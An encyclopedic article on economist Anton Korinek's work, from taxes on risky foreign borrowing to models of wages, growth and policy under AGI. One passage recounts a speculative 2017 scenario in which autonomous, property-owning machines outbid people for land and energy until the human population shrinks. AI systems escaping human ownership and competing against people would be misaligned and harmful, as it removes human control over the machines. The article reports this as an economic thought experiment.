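# Anton Korinek: from the economics of financial crises to the economics of artificial general intelligence

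## Financial crises and capital flows, 2001 to 2017

Anton Korinek is an Austrian-born economist who became known for his models of financial crises in emerging economies and turned, from 2015, to the economics of artificial intelligence. He is a professor at the University of Virginia, on leave since March 2026 to lead work on transformative AI at the AI company Anthropic. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work humans can do; some definitions add physical work. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, whether or not it counts as AGI. Korinek used his crisis models to explain how people who each act sensibly can hurt one another through market prices, and what a government might do about it. He carried much of this work into his research on AI, where he asked similar questions about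 machines and wages.

### Vienna, Columbia and the first posts

Korinek won a silver medal at the International Chemistry Olympiad in 1996. He studied law and economics at the University of Vienna and finished a master's degree there in 2000 under Alexandre Lamfalussy, the central banker who had run the forerunner of the European Central Bank. According to his curriculum vitae (Korinek 2025), he was head of IT at an Austrian investment firm from 1999 to 2001. The Institute for New Economic Thinking, a foundation that later funded some of his research, describes his work in those years as "at the intersection of IT and finance".

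Korinek began a PhD at Columbia University in New York in 2001. His first-year macroeconomics professor was Joseph Stiglitz, who won the Nobel Prize that year. Stiglitz went on to employ him in research, advise his dissertation and write papers with him, eventually including papers about AI. In Columbia Economics' *Alumni Spotlight*, Korinek credits Stiglitz with "the most formative influence" on his development as an economist. He finished his dissertation, *Dollar Borrowing in Emerging Markets*, in 2007, a year before the global financial crisis drew wide attention to its subject. He then taught as an assistant professor at the University of Maryland until 2013 and at Johns Hopkins University until 2018. During those years he was repeatedly a visiting scholar at the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

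### How a crisis feeds on itself

The dissertation went against what had recently been orthodoxy. Korinek (2020) recounts in *Managing Capital Flows* that academics and policymakers in the early 1990s broadly agreed that money should move freely across borders, and that the standard models, which assumed perfect markets, implied that any government limit would make people worse off. After the crises in Mexico, East Asia and Russia, Guillermo Calvo and Paul Krugman described how falling currencies had wrecked borrowers' balance sheets. Korinek was among the economists who then asked whether those borrowers had taken on the right amount of risk before the crises.

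Suppose firms and households borrow in dollars but earn much of their income from things foreigners do not buy, such as housing or haircuts. Lenders will lend only up to some fraction of that income, since a court would let them recover no more. Then exports drop, or foreign investors get scared, and the lenders want their money back. Residents cut their spending to repay them. Lower spending reduces the price of local goods relative to internationally traded goods, and in the model that relative price is the exchange rate. Local income is now worth fewer dollars and supports less borrowing, so residents have to repay still more and cut spending again, a spiral economists call financial amplification.

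A Thai firm that owed a million dollars in March 1997 owed about 26 million baht. A year later it owed 47 million.

Even a borrower who knows the exact odds of a crisis and saves for it reasonably ignores how his own repayment affects the exchange rate, because one borrower among millions cannot move a currency. Together, though, borrowers do push the currency down, which shrinks everyone's collateral. This is a pecuniary externality, a harm or benefit that one person's choices impose on others through market prices. Such effects are usually harmless, since the buyer gains whatever the seller loses from a lower price. In a crisis, the gains no longer offset the losses, because the losers are people whom lenders have cut off and who badly need each dollar.

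A tax on borrowing can correct this, just as a tax on smoke corrects pollution. *Capital Controls or Macroprudential Regulation?* (2014), which Korinek wrote with the IMF economist Damiano Sandri, explains why some restraint must be beneficial. The first dollar cut from borrowing hardly hurts the borrower, who was nearly indifferent about borrowing it, but it brings appreciable relief in a crisis.

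A hypothetical example shows how to calculate the tax. Suppose that each dollar of repayment cuts spending by $1, and that each dollar of lost spending tightens borrowing limits by $0.50. The lost borrowing cuts spending by another $0.50, which tightens limits by $0.25, and so on. In total, spending falls by 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1/(1 − 0.5) = $2. The borrower counted only the first dollar. The other dollar is borrowing that the spiral took away from the country at large. If people in the crisis would pay a premium of 60 cents to get a dollar of that credit back (its "shadow value" is 0.6), and the chance of a crisis is 5%, the tax that makes the borrower face the full cost is 0.05 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.03, or 3% of the loan.

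### Which debts to tax

*Regulating Capital Flows to Emerging Markets* (Korinek 2017, a working paper published as an article in 2018) replaced the made-up numbers with estimates from seven crises. In Thailand, domestic spending fell 15% below its trend in 1998. Korinek doubled this, on a conventional assumption about how much people dislike a drop in consumption, to get a shadow value of 0.30. Over the same year the current account, which records what a country earns from and pays to the rest of the world, swung by 8.2% of GDP. A little over half of the lost spending therefore reflected lost foreign credit, which puts the knock-on loss at about $1.21 for each dollar that left, compared with $1 in the example. Multiplying 0.30 by 1.21 gives about 36 cents of damage per dollar leaving Thailand, which the person moving the money had no reason to count.

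The tax also depends on the type of financing. Allowing for inflation and interest, a dollar loan cost Thai borrowers 1.77 times its original value to repay in the crisis, while a loan in baht cost 1.01 times. Foreigners who sold Thai shares got back 0.59 times their original value, because share prices had fallen so far. With one crisis every twenty years, the tax on dollar debt comes to 0.05 × 0.36 × 1.77, or 3.2%. (The 0.6 in the example is double the shadow value Korinek measured for Thailand; in his calculation, the depreciation makes up the rest.) Foreign direct investment in new plants needs a tax close to zero, because investors cannot pull a factory out of the country in a panic.

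| Crisis | Tax on dollar debt | Tax on local-currency debt | Tax on shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand, 1998 | 3.20% | 1.83% | 1.07% |
| South Korea, 1998 | 3.94% | 2.23% | 1.52% |
| Malaysia, 1998 | 0.94% | 0.62% | 0.30% |
| Indonesia, 1998 | 0.67% | 0.18% | 0.09% |
| Russia, 1998 | 0.73% | 0.22% | 0.09% |
| Turkey, 2001 | 0.73% | 0.47% | 0.22% |
| Argentina, 2002 | 0.49% | 0.16% | 0.16% |

The abstract loosely summarizes these results as taxes of "up to 3%" on dollar debt, but two countries come out above 3% and the other five below 1%. The ranking of the columns holds nearly everywhere and is more robust than the tax levels, which are proportional to the assumed dislike of lost consumption. Indonesia and Russia score low partly because, as Korinek acknowledges, their slumps lasted so long that they dragged down the trend against which he measured the loss. His full simulation of the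 Thai economy gave a tax of 2.88% on dollar debt, but he had tuned it to reproduce the same crisis, so its agreement with the table is only a modest check.

The taxes in the table are also calculated for an economy that has no tax yet. Once borrowers in the simulation faced the tax, they insured themselves better and the spiral weakened, so the lasting tax needed on crisis-time repayments was 18.1%, down from the initial estimate of 32.5%.

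Earlier work had stressed how much countries borrow. Korinek's 2010 paper with Olivier Jeanne and a 2011 paper by Javier Bianchi both modelled economies in which foreign-currency debt was the only contract available, so the only possible mistake was to borrow too much. When borrowers can choose among dollar loans, local-currency loans and shares, their mistake is mostly choosing the wrong type of financing. Korinek tested this by simulating a government that had to tax every kind of inflow at the same rate. The best such rate, 1.54%, produced a welfare gain worth less than 0.01% of consumption, compared with 0.50% when the government could tax risky flows and safe ones at different rates. Taxing them differently also reduced the fall in spending in a crisis from 15.6% of GDP to 6.0%, while total borrowing in normal times hardly changed.

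The model lets borrowers buy insurance against every possible event, so how far its result applies to a real country depends on whether borrowers there have that choice. Korinek defends this assumption by citing evidence that emerging economies now issue a wide range of liabilities. This was much less true in earlier decades, when foreign lenders often accepted only dollar debt.

### Two instruments instead of one

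All of these models left out domestic lenders, so economists could not use them to study the choice finance ministries face between capital controls and macroprudential regulation. Capital controls tax or limit financial flows between residents and foreigners, while macroprudential regulation limits borrowing from any lender to protect the financial system as a whole. If every lender is foreign, the two are equivalent.

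Korinek and Sandri (2016), in the revised *Capital Controls or Macroprudential Regulation?*, added domestic savers to the model. Money repaid to a foreign bank leaves the country, while money repaid to a domestic saver stays and is partly spent on local goods, which supports the exchange rate. A country therefore benefits in a crisis from having richer savers as well as less indebted borrowers. Capital controls affect both groups by raising the domestic interest rate above the world rate, which rewards saving. Macroprudential rules add a further restraint on borrowers alone.

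They set the model to match the East Asian crisis countries, with foreign debt of 40% of GDP, a 25% fall in the exchange rate, a swing in the current account to a surplus of 10% of GDP, and again a 5% chance of crisis. The right tax on borrowers came to about 3.9%. The right tax on savers was half that, because in a crisis a saver spends only half of an extra dollar, while a borrower cut off from credit spends all of it. A capital control of about 2% applies to both groups, and a macroprudential tax of about 2% on borrowers makes up the rest. The benefits are modest, with the current account swinging by about 2% of GDP less and the currency ending up about 4% stronger than it would have been.

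In rich countries, falling asset prices are a greater danger than the exchange rate. Savers' wealth does not support asset prices in the model, so macroprudential rules are enough for these countries. Korinek and Sandri recommend that countries phase out capital controls as they develop.

### From theory to policy

After 2008, interest rates in rich countries fell close to zero, money poured into emerging markets, and some governments there restricted inflows before these estimates appeared. In *Stemming the tide*, an article for policymakers written about two years after the crash, Korinek named Brazil, Indonesia, Korea, Peru, Taiwan and Thailand among the countries that had introduced or tightened controls in recent months. He advised them to tax short-term dollar debt and spare direct investment. He preferred taxes to the older method of making foreigners keep part of their money in accounts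 that pay no interest, which costs an investor eight times as much when interest rates are 2% as when they are 0.25%. He also wanted the tax charged daily on the stock of foreign holdings, because investors who expect a tax on inflows rush in before it takes effect. He wrote that such a rush had blunted Brazil's latest tax increase.

In the model Korinek presented in *Hot Money and Serial Financial Crises* (2011), written for an IMF conference, a crisis in one region lowers world interest rates, capital flows to another region, and that region borrows more than is safe. He estimated the optimal tax on capital inflows at close to 2% and noted that several emerging economies had recently enacted measures in that range. The similarity makes his estimate look practical, but it isn't evidence that those countries based their measures on his work.

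Critics of capital controls have long objected that they leak, and Korinek himself wrote of "armies of traders" at work on every hurdle. The evidence supports much of their case. *Managing Capital Flow Volatility*, a 2020 review by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, reports that controls seem to have only a limited lasting effect on the volume of inflows. But it finds stronger evidence that they shift the mix from debt towards shares and from short-term debt to longer-term debt. Korinek replies that his aim is to change the mix. This is a good answer for the 2018 article. It helps less with the 2% capital control in his paper with Sandri, because that figure comes from a version of the model with only plain bonds, where a control can work only by changing how much people borrow and save.

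The same 2020 review is the clearest documented use of his work in policy. In 2012 the IMF had adopted an "institutional view" that accepted controls on inflows, but only as a temporary measure during a surge and subject to several preconditions. Korinek's theory implies instead that the tax has to be in place in calm years, when people are taking on the debts that will hurt later. The evaluators drew on two commissioned background papers, including his *Managing Capital Flows*, and concluded that the ban on pre-emptive use lacked "solid empirical or conceptual foundations". They cited his research specifically to support the case that lasting rules on foreign-currency debt can be legitimate. Since the IMF's own office had hired him to write the paper, this shows his access to the fund as much as independent persuasion. The fund had also influenced academics. Korinek credits its economists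 with changing minds in universities after 2008, and he had been a visitor in its research department.

The IMF published a revised view on capital controls on 30 March 2022. According to the economic policy site VoxEU, the main change was that the fund now accepted that countries may need controls before a surge gets out of hand. The Bretton Woods Project, which monitors the fund, reported criticism of the revision as timid in *IMF capital control review* (2022). In *The IMF's updated view on capital controls*, published by Brookings, Korinek, Prakash Loungani and Jonathan Ostry argued that the changes went in the right direction but that the fund still placed too many restrictions on the use of controls.

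## The turn to artificial intelligence, 2015 to 2021

Korinek was still working on capital flows in 2015 when he decided to change fields. As a teenager in Austria he had taught himself programming and studied neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain that learn from examples. In the early 2010s researchers began to make fast progress with large neural networks, a method called deep learning. In Sablik's interview *Anton Korinek* (2025), for the magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, he recalls asking himself: if the brain is a very complicated neural network, and artificial ones can already do fairly powerful things, will they come to do everything else a brain does, and how soon?

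The birth of his first child that year made the timing more personal. He expected AI to become very powerful "within the next couple of decades", potentially in his own lifetime and almost certainly in his daughter's. By 2025 he thought this had taken one decade. Cole (2026) reports in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* that before Korinek joined the University of Virginia in 2018, he told his colleagues there that he was "shifting my research towards AI", and that they supported him.

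Korinek gave both interviews about ten years after the decision, so hindsight may have simplified his account, but what he wrote at the time is consistent with it. In December 2017, while Korinek was still at Johns Hopkins, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) cited a median expert estimate of 2040 to 2050 for human-level AI. He moved to AI gradually. His main article on which debts to tax came out in 2018, and he was still writing about capital flows for the IMF's evaluators in 2020.

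### When progress makes workers poorer

Korinek and Stiglitz thought economists should explain how the gains from technological progress would reach the people who lose their jobs. Economists often answer worries about machines by pointing out that progress makes society richer, so everybody can gain. Korinek and Stiglitz thought the profession had set itself "too easy a goal" by stopping there.

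Korinek and Stiglitz start from an imaginary insurance market. If people could buy insurance before they knew whether they would be workers or inventors, workers would insure against a fall in wages, inventors would pay out when the machines arrived, and every invention would leave everybody better off. Nobody can buy this insurance, because nobody can write a contract about a machine that hasn't been invented yet, and once AI is definite enough to write into a policy, the premium already reflects the danger. Taxing the winners afterwards has roughly the same effect. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore argue that redistribution brings the economy closer to what a complete set of markets would have produced, and that people who oppose it on free-market grounds have misunderstood how such a market would work.

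Without the insurance, much depends on how costly redistribution is. If it costs nothing, everyone can gain, but only if a government carries it out. If taxing the winners wastes too much, there may be no way to compensate the losers, who then have good reason to oppose the machines. Where markets work badly, an invention can hurt nearly everyone. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of American farming before the Great Depression. Better methods drove down crop prices, and farmers went broke. They could not borrow to move to the cities, so they stopped buying what city workers made.

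New technology raises inequality through two channels. First, inventors earn more than their inventions cost them, thanks to patents, rare skills or a head start. A government can spread this surplus with taxes, shorter patents and tougher antitrust policy. Second, new technology changes what everybody else earns. In a simple example, 100 workers and the owners of capital produce $100, and labor, whether human or machine, always gets half. Adding one machine that does exactly what a worker does raises output to about $100.50. Labor's half, $50.25, is now split equally among the 100 workers and the machine, so the workers get $49.75 and the machine's owner gets 50 cents. The owners of the existing capital get the other half, so they gain 25 cents without having done anything, while the workers lose 25 cents.

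Korinek and Stiglitz call this fall in wages a pecuniary externality, the same term Korinek had used for falling currencies. They make the link to his crisis work themselves, though only in passing, by citing his research with Eduardo Dávila on financial frictions. In both cases a price change hurts people who had no say in it, and a missing market leaves them without compensation. But the AI model lacks the spiral of the crisis models, in which a fall in the currency caused further falls. The remedies also differ, since Korinek had wanted to tax risky borrowing to discourage it, whereas he and Stiglitz were mostly content to accept the new machines and tax the windfall.

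In the long run, investors respond to cheap machine labor by building more of everything that works alongside it, and wages may recover completely. Even then, the labor share, the part of national income paid to workers, falls towards zero because machines do more and more of the work. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land, real wages fall and landowners collect the gains. This makes it easier to compensate workers, since taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it. It is the most hopeful result in the paper, but it assumes that a government would want to levy the tax. Korinek and Stiglitz set the politics aside as a separate and perhaps harder problem.

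Economists usually doubt that machines cause lasting unemployment, because the amount of work is not fixed and new income creates new jobs. Korinek and Stiglitz agree, with two exceptions. First, wages may be unable to fall far enough. Employers often pay more than they have to because workers who feel cheated put in less effort, and no employer can offer a livable wage to someone whose work is worth less than food and rent. Second, machines may destroy jobs faster than people can find new ones. In their account, this happened in the Depression, which ended when the Second World War moved farm workers to the cities and trained them for factories. They add that if work also gives people meaning, subsidizing jobs is better than handing out cash.

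The last part of the paper is openly speculative and draws on Thomas Malthus's 1798 argument that population grows until resources run short. Korinek and Stiglitz imagine intelligent machines that own property, act for themselves and compete with people for land and energy. The cost of computing power halves about every two years, while raising a child takes as much food and housing as ever. At first people benefit from trading with the machines. As the machines multiply, they bid up the price of land and energy until people feel they can't afford enough children to replace themselves, and the human population shrinks without anyone starving. To prevent this, a government could forbid people to sell their land to machines, which would create a kind of human "reservation", or pay people an income that keeps up with resource prices.

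This scenario depends on people losing ownership of the machines. Thomas Edsall overlooked this condition when he wrote about the paper in the *New York Times* in May 2021. In a passage that the Institute for New Economic Thinking reproduces, he described the "Malthusian destiny" as widespread technological unemployment and poverty, which could happen even if people owned every machine.

### Steering

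Korinek and Stiglitz also noted in 2017 that inventors have no particular reason to choose the inventions that are best for society, so a government might do some good by making innovation less labor-saving. They developed this idea into a theory of steering, which means using policy to influence which technologies people develop, for instance towards those that raise demand for workers. Korinek presented the theory at a conference on AI and macroeconomics in March 2020, and *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2020) set it out more fully that August.

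A government that could redistribute money freely would let firms use the most productive technology and then share out the proceeds, so it would not need to steer technological change. Korinek and Stiglitz doubted that voters would sustain transfers on the scale AI might require, and they thought jobs also give people identity and pride. They therefore studied the opposite extreme, a government that cannot transfer any money and can only choose the technology.

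One of their examples uses a task-based model, in which output comes from many tasks, each done by either labor or machines. Joseph Zeira pioneered this approach, and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built on it. In the simplest version, every task earns an equal share of income, so the labor share is the fraction of tasks that people still do. Suppose an economy has equal amounts of labor and capital. Firms automate half of the tasks, because that maximizes output, and workers get half of the income. If the government limits automation to 49% of tasks, the model's formula implies that output falls by 0.02% while workers' income rises by 2%. At 40%, output falls by 2%, workers' income rises by nearly 18%, and capital owners' income falls by almost 22%.

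The first step reduces output so little because output was already at its maximum, where a small change in any direction barely affects it. Korinek and Sandri had used the same argument for the first dollar of restraint on borrowing.

It is harder to tell which real inventions help workers. Korinek and Stiglitz favor "intelligent assistants", such as the navigation systems that let people work as drivers in cities they don't know. But they also find that making workers more productive can lower their pay if the amount of work they can do grows faster than demand for it, and they suspect that this happened to drivers on ride-sharing platforms. When labor and capital are poor substitutes, which they consider the more realistic case, a government that wants higher wages should prefer inventions that make capital more productive. Whether a tool helps workers therefore depends partly on how easily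 capital and labor can replace each other, which economists have to estimate.

Critics doubt that governments can make such judgments. *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, opposes steering in general and doesn't mention Korinek and Stiglitz. Its author recalls that in 1964 Theodore Maiman, who invented the laser, still called it "a solution seeking a problem". Officials would have to predict whether a tool will assist workers or replace them, whether the firms that use it will expand and hire, and what later inventions it will make possible. The big AI companies, which know more than their regulators, might end up writing the rules. The author would rather help displaced workers directly. When mechanical switches replaced telephone operators, the women who lost their jobs were less likely to be working years later, but the next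 generation of young women found other jobs.

Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge "practical difficulties" and reply that innovators are perhaps the people best placed to predict what their inventions will do. Maiman's laser counts against that. Acemoglu has a better answer in *Distorted Innovation* (2023). He assumes that the market is best at trying out new methods, but that the overall direction of innovation can still be systematically distorted. A government could then correct a general bias without judging individual inventions. One of Korinek and Stiglitz's proposals, to tax labor less, works this way. Labor is the most heavily taxed input to production, which rewards firms for replacing people. The objection is a bigger problem for their formal solution, which taxes each technology separately based on how it changes the earnings of every group in society, because nobody has those numbers.

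The two economists also hoped that public-spirited developers would steer technology without a tax. Klinova and Korinek (2021) made the case for this to developers in *AI and Shared Prosperity*, at a computer-science conference on AI and ethics.

### Machines that build machines

Steering is useful only while people still have work that technology could make more valuable. Korinek and Philip Trammell, then an economist at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, studied what might happen after that. Their 2020 paper, *Economic growth under transformative AI*, surveyed economists' models and found a very wide range of possible outcomes. Growth might slow down or become explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Wages might fall to nearly nothing or reach new highs. In a September 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek organized these outcomes more clearly by distinguishing between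 AI that makes more machines and AI that makes better ones.

At present, production requires both machines and workers. A second excavator is useless without a second driver, so adding machines alone soon stops raising output, and rich countries have grown by about 2% a year by making workers more productive. If machines could do all the work, including building more machines, a shortage of workers would no longer limit output. In the simplest case, output is AK + BL, where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are the amounts each machine and each worker produces. A is then also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If people keep reinvesting part of the output, K grows exponentially without any new inventions while BL stays the same, so the labor share falls towards zero.

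Natural resources would slow this growth, but perhaps not by much, since their owners receive less than 5% of income today. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if that share stayed at 5%, full automation would raise capital's share of income from 33% to 95% and multiply the long-run growth rate by more than ten. But if production can't do without a particular resource, its owners eventually receive most of the income and growth slows.

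The effects of automating research alone are less certain. Better technology raises output, which pays for more machine researchers, who improve the technology again. For the economy as a whole, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that 10% more research effort eventually improves technology by only about 3.3%, because ideas get harder to find. A 10% improvement would lead to another 3.3%, then 1.1%, and so on, for a total of 15%. As in Korinek's debt spirals, each round is smaller than the last. But 10% more research effort eventually improves computer chips by about 50% and software by more than 10%. Each round would then be larger than the one before, and growth could explode, unless research also needs something that grows only with the rest of the economy, such as data from real use.

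Wages can rise even if labor's share of income falls. Suppose workers receive 60 out of a national income of 100. If income grows tenfold and their share drops to 12%, they get 120, twice as much as before. If their share drops to 3%, they get 30, half as much as before. Trammell and Korinek conclude that theory can't determine which is more likely. Wages rise along with output if people remain even slightly different from machines, much as immigrants with different skills raise the total pay of existing workers. If robots are perfect copies of workers, wages may stagnate. They can fall if land is scarce, or if robots become so profitable that investors stop buying the equipment that makes human workers productive.

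Trammell and Korinek also use a task-based model, but in theirs more automation raises wages at first. Machines are plentiful and every task is needed, so when machines take over one task, workers can concentrate on the remaining ones, where labor is the bottleneck. In the steering example, by contrast, workers gained from less automation. The results differ because firms in the steering example have already automated as much as is efficient, so a little more automation adds almost nothing to output and only takes income from workers. In the growth model, firms would like to automate more but don't yet know how. A government would need to know which situation an industry is in before slowing automation there.

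Trammell and Korinek doubt that steering can work forever. High wages are a reason to build machines that replace workers, even if the machines are expensive, so it will be difficult to keep both growth and the labor share permanently above zero. They cite Korinek's own work with Stiglitz among the papers that express this hope.

The latest version of that work, by Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), gives much more weight to the limits of steering than the 2020 draft did. They find that steering does more good the less efficient a country's safety net is. As technology devalues labor, the benefit of steering rises at first, but past a critical threshold it declines, and the best policy shifts towards redistribution. The benefit declines because a 10% raise matters much less to a family that gets a twentieth of its income from wages than to one that lives on them. Beyond the threshold, steering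 increasingly aims to make technology benefit people in ways other than pay. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek describes steering as a way to "buy time" for building new institutions, such as a universal income that grows automatically with non-labor income.

### Virginia, GovAI and Brookings

At Virginia, Korinek has belonged to both the economics department and the Darden School of Business. He also found the Human and Machine Intelligence Group there, made up of researchers from many fields who study AI. He told Cole that the group helped him keep up with the technology and let him discuss it with people outside economics. In December 2021 he launched a graduate course on the economics of AI on the online platform Coursera.

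Korinek's second base was the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization that was then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He did not list GovAI as an affiliation in the April 2020 draft of the steering paper, but he was doing so by August. He later became its Economics of AI Lead, a title he still held in April 2024, according to his website. GovAI distributes the long version of his survey with Trammell.

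By January 2022 Korinek was at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, according to slides for *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz 2022). An undated Conference Board profile, *Anton Korinek*, gives his title as David M. Rubenstein Fellow, and by April 2024 he was a nonresident fellow. He did part of the work on the growth survey as a visiting fellow at Brookings. The Conference Board profile also lists his funders, who include the Hewlett Foundation, the Institute for New Economic Thinking and the Long-Term Future Fund, which belongs to the effective altruism movement.

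Korinek also wrote about how AI could affect developing countries, whose financial crises he had studied earlier. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), Korinek and Stiglitz warned that AI could undo the gains these countries had made over half a century by joining the world economy, because it reduces the need for labor and raw materials and favors the rich countries where the winning companies are based. Later that year the IMF published a companion paper, *Technological Progress, Artificial Intelligence, and Inclusive Growth* (2021), by Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz. Both papers propose reforms to global governance so that poorer countries share in the gains from AI.

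## AGI scenarios and a new research field, 2022 to early 2026

In September 2022, about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Korinek saw his first demonstration of a modern chatbot. He told Sablik that he was "quite blown away" and realized that powerful general-purpose systems would arrive much sooner than he had expected. He asked himself how to spend the time he had left "before machines can do better research than I can". He decided to work on the economics of AGI, especially how to make sure most people share in the gains. He also decided to stay at the forefront of using AI and pass on what he learned to other economists.

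He did the second mainly through a guide to language models for economists, which he has updated regularly since 2023. He uses the models to brainstorm, to turn his bullet points into paragraphs and to write code. Since about the fall of 2024, he has also had them derive results in economic models. He checks their work before using it, as he would a research assistant's. He hopes that economists who try the tools will notice how fast they are improving.

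### Ranking tasks by computation

Economists' task-based models usually deal with machines taking over a few more tasks. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, examines what happens as machines approach the last task. Korinek and Suh break jobs into very small pieces. Teaching economics, for instance, includes recalling a theory, decoding a student's question and reading the faces in the room. They then rank these pieces by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Adding up a spreadsheet takes very little, while walking over uneven ground takes a lot, even though people find it effortless.

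As computing power grows, machines can do everything up to a higher point in the ranking. Korinek (2024) estimates in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that the effective computing power behind the leading AI systems rises tenfold a year, because better chips and higher spending raise it fourfold and better algorithms multiply that by 2.5.

A hypothetical economy with 100 equally important tasks, 100 workers and 1,000 machines shows what this does to wages. A machine can replace one worker on any automated task. When 80 tasks are automated, each has 12.5 machines, while each of the other 20 has only 5 workers. Production needs every task, so workers are the bottleneck and earn far more than machines do. When 91 tasks are automated, each has about 11 machines, and each of the other nine has about 11 workers. An extra worker then adds no more to output than an extra machine, so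 workers earn no more than machines do.

Korinek and Suh simulate an economy with these proportions, in which tasks are very poor substitutes. Wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks and then fall by about 85%. Their formula implies that wages peak at nearly seven times the level in an economy without automation and then return to it, although output is by then eleven times as high.

This example keeps the number of machines fixed. In a real economy, automation makes capital more profitable, so people build more of it, and workers become scarce again. With 4,000 machines, workers would keep their advantage until about 98 tasks were automated. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and capital accumulation.

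In Korinek and Suh's main simulations, capital can grow by 18% a year in the long run. They assume that a machine produces half its own value each year. Subtracting 10% for wear and 4% for people's impatience leaves 36%, and people's preference for steady consumption halves that. If the tasks left to people shrink by 1% a year, wages grow by 2% a year. Faster automation raises wage growth until the tasks shrink by 9% a year, then lowers it. If the tasks shrink by more than 18% a year, automation outpaces capital growth and wages collapse, even if some tasks always remain for people.

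Wages also collapse if there is a limit to how complex human work can be and machines reach it. No amount of saving can prevent this, because investors can always build another machine that does what a worker does.

| Scenario | Assumed automation | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Tasks left to people shrink 1% a year and never run out | Grows about 2% a year | Grow about as fast as output |
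| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Growth reaches 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Growth takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks within a few years, but a long tail remains | Grows in line with wages once they recover | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

In the baseline AGI scenario, wages collapse before machines can do everything because people lose tasks at a steady pace, which makes each year's loss a larger share of the tasks they still have. That share rises from one in 20 in the first year to one in five with five years to go, which is faster than capital can grow.

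The dates are assumptions that Korinek and Suh took from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said in May 2023 that he expected AI to overtake human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". Full automation would come in 2029 or 2044, counting from the paper's publication in March 2024. The 18% growth rate is just as uncertain, since it depends on an assumption about how much a machine produces.

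Two extensions of the model have opposite effects on wages. If a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, because the scarce resource limits how much capital can be built. If machines also automate research, output and wages can grow explosively. Korinek and Suh expect both forces to matter but leave a model that combines them for later, so the long-run path of wages remains an open question in their paper.

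They also consider a government that slows automation to protect wages, for example by reserving "nostalgic jobs", such as priest or judge, for people. In the baseline AGI scenario, this government steps in from year 14, and wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The country loses little output at first, but eventually gives up almost all of what it could have produced. This fits Korinek's view that steering mainly gains time.

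### What the sceptics dispute

Many economists who have studied earlier inventions doubt that AI will ever match every human ability. They point out that for two hundred years the economy has created new jobs whenever machines took over old ones. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs combine old abilities. A "prompt engineer", who writes instructions for AI systems, has to define a goal, write, read the result and judge whether to try again, all of which people could already do. A machine with every human ability could therefore also do any new job. This reply answers the historical argument only if machines acquire every human ability, and the growth of computing power cannot prove that they will.

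A related objection is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, so trading with machines will always benefit them. Korinek accepts this but says it doesn't protect wages, because the terms of trade can get worse. The combustion engine destroyed most of the economic value of horses, even though they still have a comparative advantage over people in some things.

The model's weaker assumption is that a machine's work is a perfect substitute for a person's. Korinek and Trammell had found in their survey that wages can rise along with output if people's work remains even slightly different from machines'. Customers may also care who does the work. Korinek thinks some will want a human therapist or childminder, and that soccer fans will be less impressed by a team of robots. He also expects doctors and lawyers to serve for a while as a "human veneer", passing on an AI's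 advice. But he predicts most of these jobs will shrink as people come to trust machines and machines get better at seeming authentic. That is a guess about people's tastes, which can't be predicted from the amount of computation a task needs.

### Preparing for several futures

Korinek concludes from this uncertainty that governments should prepare plans for several scenarios and use whichever plan turns out to fit. He made this case on 1 November 2023 at a US Senate forum on AI and the workforce. According to *Addressing the US Senate, UVA Darden Professor Urges Scenario Planning* (Hendrick, 2023), majority leader Chuck Schumer and three other senators hosted the forum to educate members of Congress about AI.

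In his written statement, *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future* (Korinek 2023), he described an early version of the scenarios. AI might affect work much as electricity did, AGI might arrive in 20 years, or it might arrive within 5. He gave each scenario a probability of at least 10%. Even a 10% chance of mass impoverishment is enough to support his argument, since it is well worth insuring against.

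He recommended that Congress set up a commission of AI experts and economists to examine how well the safety net and the tax code would hold up in each scenario. He also recommended that it instruct the Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services to work out within 12 months how to implement reforms. He opposed a large universal basic income for now, because existing programs help the poor at lower cost. Instead he proposed a "seed UBI", a token payment to everyone that would get the payment system running and grow automatically if AI displaced workers. Korinek had similarly argued that taxes on risky borrowing should be in place before a crisis.

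He wrote *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* for a conference of the IMF and the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank. The paper sets out a longer list of problems: inequality, education, political stability, macroeconomic policy, competition, intellectual property, the environment and global governance.

Several of these problems arise because labor loses value. Pensions and unemployment benefits usually depend on having worked. No global institution exists to compensate the poor countries that AI would hurt. Universities would have tenured experts in subjects that few students want to pay for. Central banks judge inflation risk partly by unemployment, and might instead have to track how heavily firms use their computers and robots.

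AGI is so expensive to develop that a few companies could dominate the market, and the patent system would have to cope with machines that invent things quickly and cheaply. Running the machines could cause catastrophic pollution unless the energy is clean. Making AGI safe requires international cooperation because everyone benefits from safety but a few developers pay for it.

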